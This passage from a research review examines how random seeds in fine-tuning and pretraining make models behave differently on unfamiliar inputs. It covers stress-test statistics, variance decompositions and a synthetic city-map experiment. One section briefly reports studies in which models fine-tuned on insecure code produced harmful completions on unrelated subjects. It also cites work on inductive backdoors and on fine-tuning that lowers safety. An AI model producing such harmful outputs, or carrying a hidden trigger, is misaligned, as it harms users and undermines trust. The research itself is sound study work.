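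Longer training raised average accuracy on HANS in the experiments of Tu and colleagues, but it may not improve every weak copy. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 fine-tunings on QQP, the question-paraphrase dataset, over the usual three passes. Copies near the boundary between groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those near the centre of a group settled further into it. However, group membership made less difference to behaviour on this task. On PAWS, the stress test for paraphrases, the groups' average F1 scores (a combined measure of missed paraphrases and false alarms) were 0.436 and 0.424.

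Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, traced where in the network McCoy's copies diverge. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI, using the ten best and ten worst copies on lexical overlap. Joining two copies in the early layers reduced accuracy almost not at all. Joining them after about three quarters of the layers reduced it substantially, but only when one copy was good and the other bad. The copies had therefore kept similar early features from pretraining and differed in how their last layers used them. This supports the distinction between making a cue available and favouring it.

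In the appendix by Juneja and colleagues, fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining than BERT, did better on lexical overlap and formed no clear groups, but the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERTs. These results don't support the claim, sometimes made, that RoBERTa's fine-tunings all end in one basin. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that two models without a linear connection use dissimilar mechanisms, meaning that their predictions are insensitive to different changes in the input. If this applies to RoBERTa, its fine-tuned copies may still follow different rules that HANS doesn't reveal.

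The barriers between BERTs shrank greatly when Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. With the other weights frozen, training the final layer is a convex problem, so every run starts the second stage from nearly the same place. The random final layer therefore probably caused much of the separation between the copies, as we would expect from the theory of linear models. But accuracy on lexical overlap changed only slightly.

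### Image models with and without pretraining

McCoy's experiment had no comparison group without pretraining, so it can't show whether pretraining narrowed the spread. D'Amour and colleagues come closer to such a comparison with image models. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet from random weights and fine-tuned BiT on ImageNet 30 times. BiT is a larger ResNet that Google had pretrained on 300 million images.

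The test sets were ImageNet images with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50, from scratch | BiT, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
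| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The pretrained models were more accurate than the ResNet-50s on every test, but their scores were not consistently closer together. The spread fell by two thirds for pixelation and more than doubled for contrast and ObjectNet. Part of the increase for contrast may be because the ResNet-50s' accuracy was so low that their scores had little room to differ. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of which models would be most accurate on damaged images.

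D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the spread on ObjectNet by comparing it with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the models. The observed spread was larger for both the ResNet-50s ($p = 0.002$) and the BiT models ($p = 0.000$ to three decimal places). On the standard ImageNet test set, chance could explain the spread for both groups of models.

Individual answers did become more consistent. Two ResNet-50s disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images on average, and two BiT models on 25.3%. Some of this improvement comes from greater accuracy, because models that are right agree with each other. But the BiT models also shared many mistakes. Two of them agree on 74.7% of the images on average but can both be right on at most about 52%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%, which is nearly half of a typical model's errors. These shared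 errors could come from a bias from pretraining or from images that are hard for any model.

The comparison is also less direct than it appears in the table, because D'Amour and colleagues repeated different parts of training for the two sets of models. They trained each ResNet-50 from scratch but started all 30 BiT models from the same checkpoint, so the BiT figures leave out any variation that a second pretraining run would add. The BiT spread may also include more than the effect of the seed, because the runs used three different schemes for initialising the final layer, with ten runs each. The models differ in size as well. A cleaner test would repeat only the final training stage for one architecture, with and without pretraining, and then repeat the pretraining too.

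### Medical images

The variation can matter in practice even when a model is accurate on average. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the ten models on images from the four types of camera in the training data and from a fifth type that the models had never seen. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set was smaller, with 287 images, but its size alone would rarely produce so large a difference ($p = 0.007$).

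Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that set a referral threshold using images from its old cameras might therefore get different results after buying a new camera, depending on which copy it used.

The evidence from a second model, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Across ten copies of the model, accuracy appeared to vary more on some skin types than it did overall, but chance could account for most of this. Only one of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues tested gave a low $p$-value, 0.03, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

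### Large language models

Few researchers repeat the fine-tuning of large language models, because each run is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. Many of those who repeat it use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, compared ten full fine-tunings of RoBERTa-large with ten LoRA fine-tunings of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each of twelve language tasks. Llama's average scores usually varied less. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, the standard deviation was 0.57 points for Llama and 13.30 for RoBERTa. (A figure as high as 13 suggests that some RoBERTa runs failed, as BERT-large did on MRPC.)

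Agreement on individual questions improved less clearly. Llama's copies agreed with each other more than RoBERTa's on eight tasks and less on four. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.62 points, yet two copies gave different answers to about 19% of the questions. Copies with similar accuracy can therefore disagree on many questions, even on ID data, the only kind Bui and colleagues tested.

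Results varied more across seeds in a study of a much larger model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds and tested the resulting models on Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format | Median share of Greek in the reasoning |
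|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The scores of the three copies spanned 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. It is less clear that the copies reason differently. The low-scoring one also ignored the requested answer format on 41% of questions, so part of its deficit may come from how it presents answers. All three learned to reason in Greek, which the training examples demonstrated consistently, and wrote explanations of similar length. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the scores is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per configuration.

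Other recent studies are closer to McCoy's because they test behaviour that the fine-tuning data do not cover. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, to write insecure code. They then had the models complete sentences on unrelated subjects and rated how harmful the completions were. Compared with versions trained on secure code, two models wrote significantly more harmful completions with both seeds tested, three with only one seed, and the rest with neither.

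Those three models are weaker evidence of a seed effect than they appear. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, harmfulness on a ten-point scale increased by 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second increase was statistically significant. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the increases were 3.06 and 4.42. DeepSeek's two runs differed more than Llama's, but DeepSeek counts as consistent because both of its increases were statistically significant.

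Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the harmful behaviour usually appeared late in training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant increase in harmfulness, but further training produced the harmful completions. On HANS, by contrast, longer training had helped. Developers therefore can't rely on task performance to decide when to stop training, because behaviour elsewhere may still be improving or getting worse.

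The seed sometimes determines whether a model generalises at all. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on identical data, extended a pattern to unseen cases with some seeds but not others, with no corresponding change in training loss. In other cases the seed changes only the size of an effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five fine-tunings of a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the same instruction data gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, but all five raised harmfulness substantially.

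*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some evidence that the starting model matters more than the details of the run. It varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong runs that behaved better on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. The models' activations on those questions before fine-tuning also predicted how well they would behave afterwards. This fits the idea that pretraining, or the instruction training that follows it, had already determined much of the outcome. However, the experiments tried only a few schedules, so other solutions may exist.

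All of these studies of large models used far fewer runs than McCoy's 100, and two or three seeds can reveal a large spread but can't rule one out. Varying only the fine-tuning seed also can't show how much of the variation comes from the pretraining run, which may account for most of it. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each and attributed 89.9% of the variance to the pretraining seed.

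## Repeating the pretraining with different random seeds

McCoy's 100 copies of BERT all came from one pretraining run, and the 30 BiT models all came from another. If a pretraining run determines how a model treats some kind of unfamiliar input, every copy inherits that treatment, and fine-tuning with new seeds can't show that a different run might have led to a different treatment. The same limit applies to everyone who adapts a released checkpoint, because they all start from just one of the models that the pretraining procedure could have produced. To find out whether the ambiguity now arises during pretraining, researchers have to pretrain the same model several times with different seeds, fine-tune each result several times, and compare how much variation comes from each stage.

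Let $Y$ be a fine-tuned model's score on a stress test and $S$ the pretraining seed. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S)\big]$$

Experiments with one checkpoint measure only $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S)$, the spread among models fine-tuned from that checkpoint. They say nothing about $\mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S])$, the spread between the average scores of different checkpoints. Call the between-checkpoint share of the total $\rho$. With $k$ fine-tunings per checkpoint, we can estimate it from the $F$ statistic, which is $k$ times the variance of the checkpoint averages divided by the average variance within a checkpoint:

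$$\hat\rho = \frac{F-1}{F-1+k}$$

### BERT pretrained five times, then twenty-five

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times on the same text and fine-tuned each of the five checkpoints 20 times per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at it, with correlations to human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90.

They then checked whether the models associated professions with a gender. For a profession such as doctor, they compared two similarity ratings:

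$$\Delta_{\text{doctor}} = \mathrm{sim}(\text{"a woman is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{"a man is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"})$$

For a model that makes no such association, $\Delta$ should be about zero for every profession. D'Amour and colleagues correlated $\Delta$ with the percentage of women in each profession according to US employment statistics. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the stereotype, so a model doesn't need the stereotype to do well.

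The table gives some of the $F$ values that D'Amour and colleagues report, with the share of variance that each implies for $k = 20$.

| Measure | $F$ | Share due to the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity: accuracy | 5.66 | 19% |
| Sentence similarity: gender correlation | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronouns: accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronouns: gender correlation | 7.91 | 26% |
| MNLI: accuracy on genres in the training data | 1.71 | 3% |
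| MNLI: accuracy on new genres | 20.18 | 49% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| MNLI with spelling errors added | 25.11 | 55% |

The pretraining seed hardly affected accuracy on familiar MNLI genres but did affect results on HANS and the other stress tests. The 71% for pronouns is a large share of a tiny variance. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning therefore fully determines how the model behaves, and fine-tuning accounts for more of the variation on most of these stress tests. These shares are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. For the gender correlation on sentence similarity, a standard 95% interval runs from about 10% to 80%, and D'Amour and colleagues doubt that the data meet the assumptions behind such calculations.

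The checkpoints already differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test in which a language model chooses between stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and nonsensical completions, the overall scores of the five checkpoints spanned 3.35 points. That was a wider range than among the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. The checkpoints were more consistent in avoiding nonsense, which is close to the pretraining objective, than in handling stereotypes, which the objective does not directly address.

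Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the smaller BERT-base 25 times. They distinguish an artifact (one particular checkpoint) from the procedure that produced it, and point out that most published findings about BERT concern a single artifact. In their main example, they froze each checkpoint, trained a small classifier on top of it five times to resolve pronouns, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the correlation between the model's bias and employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Retraining the classifier explained some of this range, but differences between the checkpoints accounted for a large part.

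They also tried to reduce the bias by continuing each pretraining run on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 with almost no change in accuracy, but correlations for individual seeds still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A researcher who compared an untreated checkpoint at 0.2 with a treated one from another seed at 0.4 would have concluded that the treatment increased the bias.

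For this reason, Sellam and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples both the pretraining seeds and the test examples. They used it to test whether pretraining on swapped text from the start worked even better, and got a $p$-value of 0.13. Resampling only the seeds, as if the 60 occupations were the only ones that mattered, would have given a misleading 0.005.

### Evidence that pretraining is stable

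Later work on models that generate text is more reassuring, at least at first sight. The largest public collection, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), adds 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within a size, accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar and rose and levelled off at about the same points in training. The only two outliers, both with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in training loss. A developer would notice such spikes, so these two runs are more like the failed fine-tuning runs of BERT-large than like underspecification.

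Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. $\kappa$ between seeds settled at about 0.5. If the models chose each of four answer options equally often, two models with that $\kappa$ would agree on 62.5% of questions.

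The collection also showed large variance on measures of gender bias, as BERT had. Van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to small and poorly made bias tests rather than real differences between models. That objection partly applies to the BERT results too. Differences that persist over 20 fine-tunings are real for the sentences tested, but may not carry over to other sentences about gender.

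Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds per size from the same collection and compared the models' full predictions for the next token. If $p_\theta$ and $p_{\theta'}$ are the predictions of two runs after the text $s_{<t}$, their measure of convergence is

$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\big)\big]$$

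where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The runs grew alike early on, while they were learning how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though every one of them was getting better at prediction. After that the larger models slowly converged again, and the smallest never did. Convergence was best for frequent words and for function words such as "the". On rare words the runs ended up further apart than they had been at the start, when all of them were predicting almost uniformly. Pretraining data thus seem to pin down what they show often and leave more freedom elsewhere, although larger models may have less of it.

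There is little evidence from models above a billion parameters. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), studying a different question in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model three times on 21 billion tokens. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks, and scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement. Such averages can hide larger differences. On the part of BLiMP about words like "any" and "ever", which are acceptable only in certain contexts, the runs scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5. These figures are also averages over six checkpoints from each run, which smooths out some of the noise.

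*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less stable results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many individual benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the data order was fixed. The loss, however, varies little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of five 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.008, and the deviation was nearly as large when only the initial weights or only the data order changed.

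Similar losses and benchmark averages are weak evidence against underspecification. None of these stability studies fine-tuned its models on an ambiguous task and then tested them on unfamiliar input.

### Two hundred and seventy-eight maps of the world

Yang and Park repeated pretraining with different random seeds in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using models small enough to pretrain hundreds of times. Their artificial world contains 5,175 cities with known coordinates. The pretraining text identifies cities only by number and states geometric facts about them, such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995. A model has to learn something like a map to predict these statements well.

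Yang and Park pretrained 278 six-layer Transformers that differed only in initial weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task, which was to give the signed angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The OOD test mixed cities from both regions. The task is underspecified in the usual sense because a model can fit the fine-tuning data with two separate maps, but must join them to answer the mixed questions.

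The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on held-out questions of the familiar kind was 0.89, counting an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as evidence of generalisation. Of the 278 runs, 216 did not reach that level and only 15 reached 0.30.

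Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which runs would succeed. It had a correlation of −0.41 with OOD accuracy, but the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from earlier checkpoints with the same held-out loss. OOD accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the results from the finished runs, so the difference between good and bad runs was already present at those checkpoints.

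The 89.9% figure for the pretraining seed's share of the variance comes from seven of these models. Yang and Park picked them to cover the whole range of outcomes, which inflates the share. With 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned ten times, the share was 73.6%, which is the better estimate.

They also couldn't find initial weights or a data order that reliably led to good scores. They took ten runs and pretrained a new model for every combination of one run's initial weights with another's data order. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other initial weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two runs it drew on had scored 0.30 and 0.25. Each combination was run only once, but the pattern suggests that a developer can't count on a seed that worked before to work again with different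 data.

### Transplanting a representation

Yang and Park suspected that the runs differed in their internal maps and tested this by changing the maps directly. In one experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, which raised average OOD accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates between cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the gain came from the correct geometry and not from having a consistent label for each city.

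They also copied the map of a successful run, the teacher, into runs that had failed. The recipient continued pretraining on ordinary text with an added penalty for differing from the teacher inside the network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}(\theta) = \big\|h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\big\|^2$$

where $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the activity after the fifth layer on text $x$. The penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained other copies of the recipients to match the teacher's predictions of the next token, which copies its behaviour without directly copying its map.

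| OOD accuracy after fine-tuning | Failed run A | Failed run B | Run that never saw the two regions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Teacher's behaviour copied | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Teacher's representation copied | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Training the recipients to copy the teacher's behaviour made them agree with it more often on the pretraining text, but did not help on the new task. Two models can therefore behave nearly identically on everything that pretraining tests and still be different starting points for fine-tuning, which means the pretraining task is itself underspecified.

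The last column comes from a set of models whose pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs on such models generalised. The 25 attempts to supply the missing relations after pretraining didn't help either. In this world, the pretraining data determine whether a joint map is likely to form, and when the data allow one, the seed determines whether a given run forms it.

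Yang and Park attributed the failed runs' good performance on familiar questions to fine-tuning, which can distort pretrained features. When they penalised changes to a model's own map during fine-tuning, ID accuracy, which had been high for nearly every run, ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with OOD accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Runs with a poor map had been fitting the task by reshaping that map, and under the penalty many could no longer fit the task. This is potentially useful to developers, because with the penalty, ordinary held-out accuracy was a good predictor of which runs would fail on mixed questions, and measuring it requires no OOD data.

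### How far the toy world carries

A share of 74% is well above the 16% to 55% that the BERT stress tests in the table imply. Part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning setup. Fine-tuning BERT for a task adds a final layer with random weights, whereas the city models answer the new task as text, through their existing output layer. The city models' fine-tuning seeds changed only the order of the data, so fine-tuning introduced less randomness.

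The task also depends on a single map that joins two regions, and most runs did not form a usable one. Ordinary text describes the same facts in many overlapping ways, so it may leave fewer such gaps. Copying a good map only partly repaired failed runs, raising them to about 0.28, far below the 0.90 that true coordinates allowed. Yang and Park could not identify which property of a map makes it good.

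They repeated part of the work with the public Pythia language models, which have ten pretraining seeds at each of two sizes. They wrote a small corpus about invented people, stating which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, the corpus also included the question of which country the person lives in. The OOD test used the same question for the other 160, so a model had to combine two facts that appeared only separately in the corpus. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the seeds with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 across those with 410 million. Each seed was fine-tuned only once in this comparison, so the ranges combine the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

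The transplant worked here too. In the worst of the smaller models, copying a strong seed's representation at layer 10 of 12 raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the model close to its own original representation reached 0.26. In the larger models, the gain appeared only in deep layers and with a light penalty, and copying behaviour again had little effect. These results make it likely that real language models also have seed-dependent differences that affect fine-tuning, but they don't establish how large those differences are in models a thousand times bigger.

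### Switching rules during a single run

The outcome can also depend on when pretraining stops. Wen, Wu and colleagues, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), tracked four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters through pretraining. They used prompts whose examples fit two rules. One prompt gives three correctly solved arithmetic problems, whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and ends with 68 − 60. A model answers 8 if it does the arithmetic and 4 if it continues the sequence.

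OLMo3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues found similar jumps on other tests, including whether a model fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaves elsewhere. A single further training step did not cause a switch, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses. In a small test, they continued pretraining on data selected to favour one rule or the other, and the model adopted the favoured rule.

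The choice of checkpoint mattered after further training as well. Wen and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The better one, taken after 4.5 trillion tokens, gained more on science questions after training on mathematics. It was also less likely to give a harmful answer when supplied with its opening words. It even beat the final checkpoint. But the comparison covers only a few hand-picked checkpoints, and doing well on one ambiguous prompt often didn't predict doing well on another.

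In the city world, a run's outcome was largely settled partway through pretraining and then persisted. OLMo3's outcome kept changing even after trillions of tokens. If large models generally behave this way, several small changes could have produced a different model, such as using a different seed or stopping a few days earlier.

### Models that developers pretrain only once

The largest repeatedly pretrained models that van der Wal and colleagues mention are ten versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which remain unreleased. They stopped their own collection at 410 million parameters because of the cost, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could afford to repeat only one of their configurations. Developers usually pretrain a frontier model once. This gives only one value of $S$, so nobody can estimate $\mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S])$, however many times they fine-tune the model.

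When copies of such a model agree on an unfamiliar input, users can't tell whether any competent pretraining run would have led to the same answer or whether it was an accident of this run. Comparing models from different companies doesn't resolve this, because those models differ in data, size and training method as well as in seed. Intermediate checkpoints, where a developer keeps them, are a partial substitute for repeated runs. They can show that a behaviour was unstable during the run, but a behaviour that stayed constant from early on might still have come out differently with another seed.

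## Comparing ways of fine-tuning: when adaptation damages pretrained features

A developer with only one pretrained model can still choose how to adapt it, and the choice affects how much of the pretraining is preserved. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that full fine-tuning usually gave higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy but lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than linear probing. They also proved that fine-tuning can perform poorly on OOD inputs even when the pretrained features are perfect.

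### How fine-tuning distorts features

The theorem is about a network with two linear layers:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The matrix $B$ comes from pretraining and turns an input with $d$ dimensions into $k$ features. The vector $v$ is the new final layer, usually called the head. Linear probing trains $v$ alone, and full fine-tuning trains $v$ and $B$ together. With squared error on training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient for the features is

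$$\nabla_B L = -2\sum_i \big(y_i - v^\top B x_i\big)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

Every term ends in a training input, so if a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u = 0$ and $Bu$ never changes. Fine-tuning therefore alters the features along the directions that the training data cover and leaves the others unchanged. The same head is applied to both, so as it adapts to the altered features, it may no longer suit the unaltered ones.

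In the logistic regression of Theorem 4.1, fine-tuning doesn't change the pretrained model's predictions in directions that the training data don't cover. In a two-layer model, fine-tuning can change these predictions because the head changes.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two-dimensional inputs and a single feature. For example, suppose the true rule is $w = (2, 2)$, so that $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the pretrained feature is $B = (1, 1)$. This feature is perfect because doubling it gives the right answer for every input. The only training example is $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 2$.

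Linear probing solves $v \times 1 = 2$, so $v = 2$ and the combined weights $vB$ are $(2, 2)$, which is the true rule.

Full fine-tuning starts with the same $B$ and, say, $v = 0$. The second entry of $B$ stays at 1 because the training input is zero there. With very small steps, the head and the first entry $b_1$ change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(2 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(2 - v b_1)\,v$$

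Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $-1$. Training stops when $v b_1 = 2$. Together these conditions give $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$, so the combined weights are $(2, 1.25)$. The model fits the training example but predicts 1.25 instead of 2 at $(0, 1)$.

Stopping early would not help. The prediction at $(0, 1)$ is simply $v$, which climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

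Other starting values for the head give other answers:

| Method | Head at the start | Final head | Final $B$ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | any | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1.41 | (1.41, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 2.91 | (0.69, 1) | 2 | 2.91 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 2, from probing | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

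Developers usually initialize the head randomly, so three of them could fine-tune the same checkpoint on the same data and get three different predictions at $(0, 1)$. The pretrained feature had determined the prediction, but full fine-tuning made the prediction depend on the random seed again. Probing first avoids this because the probed head already fits the training example, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

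Probing's advantage depends on how good the feature is. If the true rule were $(2, 0)$, probing would still give $(2, 2)$ and would be wrong by 2 at $(0, 1)$, while fine-tuning from $v = 0$ would be wrong by only 1.25 there.

### The theorem and its conditions

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of full fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_*\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_*\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

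Each quantity corresponds to a condition:

- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the OOD data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest eigenvalue. It is positive only if the OOD data vary in every direction, including those absent from training. This is the sense in which the shift must be large.
- $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between $R_0$, the directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $S^\perp$, the directions orthogonal to the training data. Its cosine is zero if some pretrained feature responds only to directions in the training data.
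- $\varphi$ measures how far the initial head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_*$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2|$. A random or zero head is usually far away.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. If it is large, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is useless.

The remaining symbol, $w_*$, is the true rule. The bound holds at every moment of fine-tuning, so it applies even if a developer stops at the best possible time.

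As the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower error, because if the features are slightly wrong, no linear head can fit the training data exactly, while fine-tuning can correct the features in the directions that data covers. Probing first and then fine-tuning has zero OOD error if the features are perfect, but Kumar and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features.

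### Ten distribution shifts

They then tested the predictions on real networks by adapting a pretrained model to each of six ID datasets in three ways. They chose the settings by ID accuracy and measured accuracy on ten OOD test sets. Average ID accuracy was 82.9% for probing, 85.1% for full fine-tuning and 85.7% for probing followed by fine-tuning. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent. The figures for probing followed by fine-tuning on the four ImageNet tests appear in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023).

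| Shift | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| FMoW: North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Living-17: new kinds of familiar animals, such as polar bears after black bears | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
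| CIFAR-10 to STL, another set of small photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30: like Living-17, with broader categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of its test set | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

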